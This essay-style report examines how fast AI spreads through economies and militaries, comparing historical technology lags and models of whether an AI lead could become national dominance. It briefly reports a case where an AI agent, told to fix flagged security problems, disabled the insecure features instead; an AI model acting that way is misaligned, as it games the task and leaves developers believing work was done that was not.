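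Software needs permission to run on military networks. Stanley said in September 2026 that getting it could still take 18 months from when a need is announced. Changing suppliers is difficult too. Anthropic was the only company providing Maven's language models when it refused to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", but a senior official admitted that connecting other models to classified systems took a lot of work.

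Soldiers need to know how to use a system and when to rely on it. The US Army is developing an eight-hour course for Maven operators, but experience with drones suggests short courses are not enough. From 2014 the army paired its Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an older drone that could not fly in the same weather. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war, but the army kept the arrangement until 2025. In 2024, during fighting against the Houthis in Yemen, a warship's captain postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

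Commanders must also approve most attacks. Pilots reported waiting five minutes for permission in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. An autonomous drone that needed the same permission would face the same delay.

### What a major war would change

Steckler expects a total war with a country like China to remove the political and administrative barriers first. Congress would pass budgets quickly, and officials would loosen the purchasing rules. Officers would give up old habits once those habits got people killed. Testing would take less time, as it now does in Ukraine, where approving a new drone used to take one to two years and can now take two weeks. Commanders could approve attacks faster, though they would still have to follow the law of war.

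Shortages of parts would remain because the United States depends on China for batteries, rare earths and many of the simple chips that control a drone's flight and radio. Congress could repeal the restrictions on Chinese parts, but China would be very unlikely to sell the parts to an enemy. American factory workers also earn about ten times as much as Ukrainian ones, so the same number of drones would cost the United States much more.

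Training takes time even in a war for survival. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine receive F-16 fighters, and Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first aircraft arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently. Small drones are much easier to learn to fly, but soldiers say a new pilot still needs about three months to become minimally effective.

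### Cheap weapons and expensive systems

Scharre argues that the United States no longer has a clear lead in the technologies that are changing war. Stealth aircraft and precision weapons gave it an advantage for decades because they were hard to copy. But small drones use parts from the hobby market, and Chinese AI models trail American ones by only a few months. He thinks advantage now depends on which armed force adopts the technology first and uses it best.

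His main example is Iran, which launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones during the war. They destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and killed seven American service members. The United States used about half of its Patriot interceptors. Each interceptor costs around $4 million, while an Iranian Shahed drone costs $35,000 or less.

These losses show that cheap, accurate weapons can hurt a superpower, but they reveal less about AI. Horowitz says in Lindsay's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* that such weapons do not need a chatbot or any other advanced model. Missiles, a much older technology than AI drones, caused some of the most expensive American losses, including a $300 million early-warning aircraft.

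Others expect AI to favour the richest states. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, who has an obvious interest in the matter, calls it a "have, have-not world" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Anyone can download a good language model, but Maven also needs satellites, secure networks and aircraft that can reach the targets it finds. The Pentagon has asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in 2027, and it plans computing centres of more than 100 megawatts each. A poorer country would run short of computing power much sooner than the Pentagon, which Stanley says still does not have enough.

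Scharre accepts part of this argument. He compares computing power to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age and wants tighter controls on chip sales to China. The United States has more than 4,000 data centres and China about 400, according to the Modern War Institute's essay, but China can generate more than twice as much electricity. Large-scale military AI may therefore widen the gap between these two countries and everyone else without giving either a secure lead over the other.

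A $300 guidance module helps any army that can build cheap drones, while Maven is most useful to a state that already has satellites and bombers. In the Iran war, American forces could strike targets across the country but could not stop Iran from hitting their bases. Iran also attacked commercial data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, so the computing power that AI depends on has become a target.

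## The causes of past delays, and whether they apply to AI

Steam engines, machine tools, electric motors and computers all took decades to raise productivity substantially, but for different reasons. Some of those reasons, such as the long life of old engines, hardly affect AI, but others still do, such as the time it takes to change laws and build factories.

The table gives the main dates for each case. The atomic bomb, which was never a general-purpose technology, is there for contrast.

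| Technology | First usable product | Wide use | Main productivity gain | Effect on power | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines, Britain | 1769 | About 1830 | 1850–70 | Small before 1850, when Britain already led | Engines burned too much coal |
| Railways, Britain and Prussia | 1825 | Early 1850s | 1850–70 | 1866 (military) | Laying track and learning to plan traffic |
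| Machine tools, United States | 1845 | 1880–1910 | 1890s (disputed) | 1890s (economic), 1940s (military) | Skills, then politics |
| Electric motors, United States | 1883 | 1919 | 1919–29 | 1941–45 (arms production) | Old engines and expensive current |
| Computers, United States | 1971 | 1993 | 1996–2004 | 1991 (military) | Reorganising firms |
| Atomic bomb, United States | 1945 | – | – | 1945, but no domination | Few bombs and aircraft |

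### How the starting date changes the lag

The length of each lag depends heavily on where the count begins. The next table gives the years from three possible starting points to the start of the main productivity gain.

| Technology | From an early working version | From the usual starting date | From a version that suited many more users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines | 138 (Newcomen's engine, 1712) | 81 (Watt's patent, 1769) | Under 10 (Lancashire boiler, early 1840s) |
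| Railways | 46 (Richard Trevithick's locomotive, 1804) | 25 (Stockton and Darlington line, 1825) | 20 (Liverpool and Manchester line, 1830) |
| Machine tools | About 72 (early milling machines, about 1818) | 45 (turret lathe, 1845) | 20 (automatic lathe, 1870) |
| Electric motors | 53 (dynamo, 1866) | 36 (first factory motor, 1883) | 2 to 5 (cheaper current, 1914–17) |
| Computers | 51 (ENIAC, 1945) | 25 (microprocessor, 1971) | 15 (IBM PC, 1981) |

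The lags in the last column are short partly because of hindsight. Historians can pick out the Lancashire boiler because productivity rose soon after it appeared. A mill owner in 1842 could not have known that it would matter more than earlier improvements.

The length of a delay also depends on the end date. Computing's delay is 20 years if measured from the microprocessor to the Gulf War of 1991, but 32 years to the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when most of the bombs that American aircraft dropped were guided.

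AI's possible starting dates include AlexNet in 2012, GPT-2 in 2019 and ChatGPT in 2022. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested a later one for programming. In February 2026 he wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison (2026) quoted. (A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code on its own.)

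AI's main productivity gain would begin around 2030 if it came five years after December 2025, or in 2048 if it came 36 years after 2012. Past lags alone are therefore not enough to date AI's effect, and the causes of the delays are a better guide.

### How quickly technologies reach new countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the delay was shorter for newer technologies. In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) calculated that the delay was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later than another. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology.

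Records often start too late to show when a technology arrived in a country, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of its growth curve. Use climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so a country whose curve was already fairly flat in the early records probably started early. For steam and motor ships, the method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States (25 years after the first American steamboat patent), 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. In almost a third of cases, the method put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented, and they discarded those results.

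*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 75 years for rail freight, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. But solar power took 56 years and electric cars 37, so fairly recent inventions can still spread slowly when they need a lot of new equipment. Those two lags also include a long wait for prices to fall, because they start from a 1954 solar cell and a 1973 prototype car.

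The shortest lags understate the real delays. Data that end in 2023 cannot show a 40-year lag for a technology launched in 2009. The figures for mobile networks also count everyone within range of a signal, including people who don't use it.

How much a country uses a technology matters at least as much as when the technology arrives. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones. *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) found that over two centuries poor countries narrowed the gap in arrival dates but fell further behind in how intensively they used technologies. Together these trends account for most of the change in how income is spread across the world. A country that gets good AI models early may therefore still gain less than a rival that uses them more.

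### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

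Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development and spread of AI into four stages. Researchers improve AI models, companies turn the models into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. A company can release a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but many will ignore its most useful features. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they note that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on a given day.

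They also argue that AI often speeds up work that was not causing the delay. Earlier technologies have already made many office tasks quick, and regulation or other outside constraints usually cause the delays that remain. In competitive fields such as law, both sides may use AI to outdo each other, with little benefit to anyone else.

AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a large 2023 survey of them. The median forecast was that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that labour would be fully automated only in 2116. This is weak evidence about diffusion, because small changes in wording moved answers by 10 to 15 years. The survey also predates the coding agents that impressed Karpathy.

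Critics reply that AI could remove some of these obstacles itself. With the dynamo, people had to redesign factories and train electricians, but AI capable of skilled work could plan its own installation, write the software that connects it to a firm's records, and teach the staff. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might speed up its own diffusion by working out how to use it well, as skilled workers did with earlier technologies.

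In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that when machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to work that needed brain power. It is unclear what work they would turn to if machines replaced brain power too.

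Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits lie outside AI systems, so better system design cannot remove them. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly with little human help.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions already look doubtful. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, which had been far behind a year earlier. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion does not depend on these predictions, because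 they expect organisations to adapt slowly even if AI's abilities improve rapidly.

### Immature technology

Early steam engines burned too much coal for most users, and engineers took decades to make them cheap to run. AI is cheap to try but often unreliable. But developers can deliver improvements faster than engine makers could, because every customer can start using a new model the day it is released, while a mill owner who wanted a better engine usually had to buy one.

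Models can still fail in ways that a competent employee would not. In October 2026 Willison relayed an account from a team using AI agents to develop a game. The team had asked a model to make the fixes that a security review called for, and the model disabled the insecure features instead of fixing them.

In medicine and transport, such errors can kill people. The American software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, by which point the doctor no longer needed a warning.

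Testing in the real world is slow. AlphaZero, an AI system that plays chess, took a few hours to become better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to expand road tests gradually for safety. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss two reasons for this delay: developers have to wait for failures to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects.

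Some firms may also postpone spending on AI because the technology is changing so quickly, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026). A firm that redesigned its work around the models of early 2025, for example, might already have had to redesign it again.

### Old equipment and redesign

American factory owners were slow to replace working steam engines and the buildings designed around them. AI, by contrast, mostly runs on computers that firms already own. Old software is more like the steam engine, because a company may depend on a program that few employees understand and that would cost too much to replace.

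AI agents are reducing that cost. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs with about 535,000 lines of code, to the programming language Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. One engineer did most of the work with support from a team. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

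Smaller companies are doing the same. Willison met an employee of a medium-sized technology company that had used coding agents to replace its separate iPhone and Android apps.

These projects are the best evidence that AI can lower the cost of its own complementary investment. But they are unusually favourable cases, because programmers can run the old and new versions of a program side by side and compare the results. A hospital reorganising its wards around AI has no such test, and its mistakes are harder to undo.

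### Skills

According to Jeffrey Ding, France had too few mechanics to spread steam engines quickly, and Japan later had too few software engineers. In an early version of their study that covered 21 countries, Comin and Hobijn (2006) found that low levels of education and limited openness to trade largely determined adoption lags where those lags mattered.

People need less training to use AI than to use a lathe or a spreadsheet because they can give it instructions in ordinary language. But when the European Central Bank surveyed more than 5,000 euro area firms in late 2025, they named lack of AI skills most often as the main barrier to wider use, followed by problems fitting AI into their existing systems. Only 7 per cent used AI significantly, while 27 per cent did not use it at all.

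OpenAI has sent engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models. Customers would need these engineers less if AI could already install itself. But the work on Bun and Copilot suggests that some software may need far fewer engineers, and agents have improved a good deal since the European survey.

Knowledge of a particular workplace may be harder for AI to replace. An experienced nurse or factory manager knows many things that nobody has written down, such as which supplier is usually late. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will have to learn this knowledge separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation. Privacy rules may also prevent companies from sharing the data AI would learn from. Korinek's argument is therefore more convincing for technical skills, which AI can learn from public code and manuals, than for local knowledge.

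### Infrastructure

Electricity took more than 30 years to reach American farms after it reached the cities. Personal computers took about 20 years to get from the first mass-market machines into most American homes, according to Appel and colleagues. When ChatGPT appeared, most people in rich countries already had the phones and internet connections they needed to use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor think immediate access to AI has made diffusion only slightly faster. In the 1990s, people waiting for computers and connections to become cheaper often tried the internet at work or at a friend's house, so they had already learned something by the time they could afford their own. AI users don't have to wait, but they still have to find out what AI does well and change how they work.

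Good infrastructure can still help one country get ahead of another. Microsoft estimates that the United States ranked 24th in the share of people using generative AI in late 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which were among the leaders, have invested heavily in fast internet connections and digital training. Neither develops models as good as the best American ones, so a country can evidently lead in using AI without leading in its development.

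### Organisation and law

France had better railway track than Germany in 1870 but no authority that could coordinate the army's trains. American air traffic control has the same problem today. It still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from not modernising it has become obvious. Better AI would not by itself make the agencies, airlines and politicians involved agree on a replacement.

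New firms may avoid some of these delays. North Carolina's new cotton mills had no old engines to replace, and a company that starts with AI likewise has no old routines to change. But it may still need licences and customers' trust, and nobody can easily start a new court system or navy.

Earlier changes, such as the move to remote work, have given some existing firms a head start with AI. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2025) found from job advertisements that remote work made firms look for more people with generative AI skills. One likely reason is that these firms had already moved more of their meetings and records online, where AI can use them.

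Doctors have reason to be cautious about using AI because they are responsible for their patients and can be sued for malpractice. An American Medical Association survey found that most used AI in 2024, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. That share may have risen with newer models, but doctors are still liable for mistakes.

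Governments can remove legal obstacles quickly in an emergency, as Ukraine did when it sped up its approval of new drones. Law may therefore delay AI less in wartime armies than in peacetime hospitals.

### Chips, memory and electricity

Software costs almost nothing to copy, but running it takes chips, memory and electricity. If AI is to make up for firms' shortage of skilled workers, every additional AI worker will need some of all three.

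Chip factories take years to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. On that schedule, a factory announced at the end of 2026 would begin mass production in 2031.

Memory is already scarce. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders have taken up about half of the available memory capacity, and it expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 per cent more in 2026 than in 2025 (Android Authority, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*).

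Electricity is the other main constraint. The International Energy Agency expects that data centres could more than double their electricity use by 2030, and that the United States and China will account for 80 per cent of the growth. In the United States, worries about living costs, jobs and the environment have led some state governments to resist new data centres. China has more electricity and faces less open opposition, but it needs advanced chips that the American company Nvidia designs. Nvidia depends on minerals whose supply China dominates, and both governments use export controls to exploit these dependencies.

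Engineers can partly avoid these limits by making models more efficient, so that each chip does more work. The memory shortage suggests that demand has been growing faster than these savings. So far, physical production is the cause of delay that applies most to AI.

### What happens when 90 per cent of tasks become almost free

According to the weak-link argument, when a product requires several tasks, the slowest one limits output. Suppose a company's 100 workers make 100 machines a year. Ninety of the workers do design, planning and paperwork, which AI learns to do almost for free. The other ten assemble and test the machines, which AI cannot do.

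If the company dismisses the 90 and changes nothing else, it still makes 100 machines a year. Its output per worker has risen tenfold, but the country has no more machines than before. To make more, the company has to retrain people for assembly and give them space and tools. It can make 400 machines a year if it moves 30 of the 90 to assembly in the first few years, and 1,000 if it moves all of them. Even cheaper AI would not raise output any further.

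In general, if all the workers can move to the remaining tasks:

output multiple = 1 / (r + (1 − r) / a)

Here r is the share of the original work that AI cannot do, and a is the factor by which AI raises productivity on the rest.

| Share of work that AI cannot do | Rest 10 times as productive | Rest 100 times as productive | Rest 1,000 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
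| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 |

These figures support part of each side's case. If AI cannot do 10 per cent of the work, raising its advantage on the rest from 100 times to 1,000 times adds only 8 per cent to output, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But if AI learns to do half of the remaining tasks, the maximum output doubles. The critics are right that AI could have a much larger effect if it can take over the difficult tasks too, perhaps by controlling robots, though somebody would still have to build them.

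Even the tenfold limit leaves room for enormous change. Output per worker takes 116 years to rise tenfold at 2 per cent annual growth, but would take 40 years at about 6 per cent and 20 years at about 12 per cent. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about bottlenecks, AI could still reorder the world's economies within a generation. The speed would depend on how quickly people changed jobs and companies built new equipment.

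The example assumes that every machine needs the same mixture of tasks. In a real economy, customers can buy more of whatever has become cheap, such as software, and less of what has not. That weakens the bottleneck, but the cheap goods also count for less in the value of output as their prices fall. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect workers to move from automated tasks to others that have kept their value, including some that do not exist yet.

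The American economy is far from the limit in the example. AI saved about 2 per cent of working hours in early 2026, so for now growth depends more on how many suitable tasks people give to AI than on the tasks it cannot do.

The weak link is easier to see in military operations. In the 2026 war with Iran, AI reportedly let American staff process far more targets a day than American forces struck. A country that can build aircraft, munitions and power stations faster than its rival may therefore gain more military strength from AI, even if their models are equally good.

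## Estimates of how fast an AI lead could become dominance

If one of two equal economies grows three percentage points a year faster than the other, it will be twice as large after 23 years, but a hundred times as large only after 156. Anyone who expects AI to make one country dominant within a decade or two is therefore predicting either a much larger growth gap than leading powers have had before, or new weapons that change the military balance before economic growth does.

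| Growth advantage, points a year | Years to twice the rival's size | Years to 100 times the rival's size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 463 |
| 3 | 23 | 156 |
| 10 | 7 | 48 |
| 26 | 3 | 20 |

Growth gaps between major economies have been small by this standard.

| Faster and slower economy | Measure | Growth gap, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and the Netherlands, 1760–1840 | Output per person | 0.5 |
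| United States and Britain, 1871–1913 | Total output | 2.5 |
| Germany and Britain, 1871–1913 | Total output | 1.0 |
| United States and the European Union, 1995–2006 | Output per hour | 0.8 |
| China and the United States, 1980–2010 | Total output | About 7 |

China's gap is by far the largest, but China was catching up and could copy methods that richer countries had developed. About half of the American gain on Britain came from faster population growth. To become twice as large in ten years as a rival that started at the same size, a country that leads in AI would have to pull away about as fast as China caught up, while inventing much of the technology itself.

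### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

At RAND, an American research institute, Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled a contest between a leader and a follower in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any work a person can. Sytsma calls an economic lead decisive if it feeds on itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The model tracks the gaps between the two economies in the quality of their AI (T), in how widely they deploy it (D) and in the hardware that runs it (H). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. In simplified form:

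yearly change in T = (a × T) + (b × the smaller of D and H)

yearly change in D = (c × T) − (d × D) − (a penalty if D exceeds H)

yearly change in H = (m × Y) − (e × H)

Y, the gap in income per person, equals T + D if hardware is plentiful and investors respond quickly. Each equation also includes a head start that lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades.

Developers learn from deployed AI (b), better AI attracts more users (c), and a richer country can buy more hardware (m), but followers close the gaps in deployment and hardware at rates d and e. The most important setting, a, is negative if followers catch up by copying the leader's technology, and positive if better AI speeds up AI research so much that the technology gap widens by itself. Sytsma calls the positive case an intelligence explosion.

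With plentiful hardware, the gaps always grow if a is positive. If a is negative, they grow when:

b × c > (−a) × d

Suppose copying would close a fifth of the technology gap and a fifth of the deployment gap each year, so the right-hand side is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the leader's advantage fades. If both are 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09 and the advantage grows, even though the follower is copying successfully.

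When hardware is scarce, the leader can instead widen its advantage by spending its extra income on more chips and data centres. The condition becomes:

b × m > (−a) × (e − m)

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen settings. The table shows the results after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Investment | Gaps shrink | Gaps grow, but income gap stays under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
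|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

To open a hundredfold gap in 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the two countries had similar populations and the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend as much in one year as the follower produced in ten. In the runs where the gap grew but stayed under a hundredfold, the leader ended up only about 30 per cent richer on average.

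Self-reinforcing AI progress was present in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. According to Sytsma's shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, those runs took a median of about ten years to reach that gap, and the fastest took three. Runs without self-reinforcing progress took about 14.5 years.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew the parameter *a* uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and so assumed self-reinforcing progress from the start in about 62 per cent of the runs. The gap reached a hundredfold in 78 per cent of those roughly 2,500 runs, but in only about 5 per cent of the other 1,500, more than half of which converged.

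How often a hundredfold gap appears depends on how likely self-reinforcing progress is assumed to be. If the chance is 10 per cent, the gap appears in about 13 per cent of cases, and if it is 50 per cent, the gap appears in about 42 per cent. These figures also depend on other settings that nobody has measured. For example, Sytsma let b and c vary from 0 to 1 because there is no historical evidence on either.

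The top of the range for a is also doubtful. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma then assumes that automated research would make progress four times as fast, that half of the gain would matter for the quality of the technology, and that a quarter would stay with the leader. The leader would therefore pull away at a rate of 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5 a year. But the model multiplies a by the existing gap, so once the leader's technology is more than 2.7 times as good as the follower's, the leader pulls away faster than the estimate supports.

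The model also keeps every setting constant for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, the gap could settle at a very large but finite size. The model is more useful for showing what a lasting lead would require than for estimating how likely one is. It suggests that analysts should check whether better AI lets the leader advance its research faster than followers can copy it.

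### What happens if AI cannot replace all labour

In RAND's model, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. Sytsma measures labour as:

effective labour per person = 1 + (n × A)

Here A is the number of AI workers per human worker, and n is how productive each AI worker is compared with a human one. Sytsma lets n range from 1 to 16. At 16, an AI worker works all 168 hours of the week instead of 40 and gets up to four times as much done per hour. If n is 1, a country with 99 AI workers per human worker has a hundred times as much effective labour as a country with none, and the hundredth AI worker adds as much as the first.

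Bottlenecks would make a hundredfold gap much harder to reach. Under the weak-link formula, AI would have to do at least 99 per cent of the work, or the leader would also need much better technology of other kinds.

In an appendix, Sytsma allows for imperfect substitution between AI and human labour and finds that a decisive lead is still possible. But the formula still assumes that enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of human labour, so it leaves out the case that matters most to sceptics, in which some human work remains essential and extra AI eventually adds almost nothing.

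Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers' median forecast for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 in one year. A forecast that unstable is poor evidence for any date, but it does show that a model of complete automation describes a world that many researchers thought was far off.

### Aschenbrenner's Gulf War analogy

Military dominance could come sooner than economic dominance, because a country can win a war without being a hundred times richer than its enemy. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then be worth as much as the 20-to-30-year lead in military technology that he thinks gave the American-led coalition its easy victory over Iraq in the 1991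 Gulf War.

If research ran at ten times its normal pace, a country would need a head start of two to three years to get 20 to 30 years ahead. At 50 times, it would need five to seven months. Aschenbrenner therefore suggests that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time.

The coalition's lead, however, consisted of weapons already built and crews who had trained with them for years, and Iraqi mistakes contributed to the result. A country with designs for better weapons would still have to manufacture them. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to solve this problem, but they would need time to multiply. He also thinks AI hackers could disable an enemy's forces without much new equipment. Hacking is more likely to give a fast advantage, but a country could not be sure in advance that it would disable every important system.

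*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives an example of how science could advance faster than procurement. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the United States Navy had deployed the last of its 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines. Security experts interviewed for the paper often named adoption as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared armed forces that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

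### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson makes the economic case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can spend its output on more of them, and they produce more output. Davidson expects growth itself to accelerate as a result, though he notes that most economists do not. He illustrates this with a formula:

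Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant. In this formula a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. If a leader starts out growing at 3 per cent a year and a follower half its size at 1.5 per cent, the leader's output would be 3.5 times the follower's after 20 years, 11 times after 30 and about 100 times after 33. The formula gives the leader infinite output a few months later, so it can describe only part of any real boom.

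Countries that trade with one another grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or alliance would need more than half of world output to be able to outgrow everyone else. For the United States, that means more than tripling its output relative to the rest of the world, which would take about 37 years with a three-percentage-point growth advantage and 12 years with a ten-point advantage.

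Davidson considers it plausible that an AI lead could become dominance because, he writes, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The comparison is generous, since by Maddison's estimates Britain's share rose from about 3 per cent in 1700 to 9 per cent in 1870, and the rise is eightfold only if measured from around 1500. A rise like the one from 1700 to 1870, which took Britain 170 years, would give the United States just over half of world output.

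The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so an alliance could reach dominance more easily than a single country could. It would still depend on others for some goods. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third, but argues that a leader could separate gradually or use the threat of separation to get better terms. If the leader's economy were doubling every year, even a large temporary loss might seem worth accepting.

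Davidson takes most seriously the objection that technology would spread to other countries and keep any one of them from outgrowing the rest. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would compete to sell their services to them. For example, a German manufacturer might use an American AI to learn how to build advanced robots in Germany. Davidson thinks one country could outgrow the rest only if its government made a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, even though this would reduce its own companies' sales. He thinks such an effort is most likely if an alliance wanted to outgrow authoritarian states, or if a small group seized power.

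A country already far ahead in AI could also claim resources in space, where nearly all of the sun's energy goes. This might make a temporary lead permanent.

### Copying, theft and open models

Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued in 2019 that even gradual AI progress could give one actor a decisive advantage, thinks Davidson overestimates diffusion. In an online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he points out that engineers take months or years to buy a foreign product, dissect it and work out how to make it. If the leader's AI were advancing technology at 100 times the normal pace, the product would be obsolete by then, because six months would bring the equivalent of 50 years of ordinary military progress.

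Davidson replies that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because a copier starts with more clues. Their disagreement depends on how good the follower's AI is. Kokotajlo was imagining human engineers copying a superintelligent AI's products, and he accepts that copying could be nearly as fast as invention if both sides had similar AI. Davidson accepts that a follower six months behind during an extremely fast intelligence explosion would be at a huge disadvantage. But he expects the explosion to run out of easy improvements, after which other countries would get almost equally good AI. If industry then needed many years to expand, those countries would have time to catch up.

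The speed of physical production therefore matters as much as the speed of research. Davidson estimates that soon after AI could do all human work, the stock of factories and machines would take about a year to double. He thinks it would have to double in under three months for a six-month lead to bring dominance. Kokotajlo thinks production could grow that fast, but calls his picture of an industrial explosion extremely uncertain.

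Established companies would also have bargaining power. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the leader offered poor terms, ASML could wait six months and work with the follower. Kokotajlo answers that a superintelligent AI could steal ASML's data, buy the company or outbid it for its suppliers.

Aschenbrenner also thinks China could erase an American lead through theft, so his argument that a lead would be decisive applies only to a country that can keep its secrets. In 2024 he judged security at American AI companies so weak that Chinese spies could steal their methods, or even a finished model. A stolen model that could do AI research would let China start its own intelligence explosion, and China could build power stations faster than the United States.

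Countries can obtain open-weight models without stealing them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. As long as some developer keeps publishing models this close to the best closed ones, a country with enough chips need not fall much further behind in the models themselves. However, a developer could stop publishing once its models became valuable enough for military research, so today's gap does not guarantee access later.

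### Nuclear deterrence and rivals' reactions

The American atomic monopoly did not bring dominance over the Soviet Union, and a country that led in AI would face rivals that already had nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even nuclear deterrents. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage them, and cheap interceptors might stop the remaining missiles.

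The attacker would need near-perfect reliability. Suppose a rival has 100 nuclear missiles and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is still 63 per cent. If missile defences also stopped 99 per cent of the survivors, the chance of any getting through would fall to about 1 per cent. But both systems would have to work the first time, without a realistic test, against an enemy that might launch as soon as it detected the attack. If the failures had a common cause, such as one undiscovered submarine, many missiles could survive.

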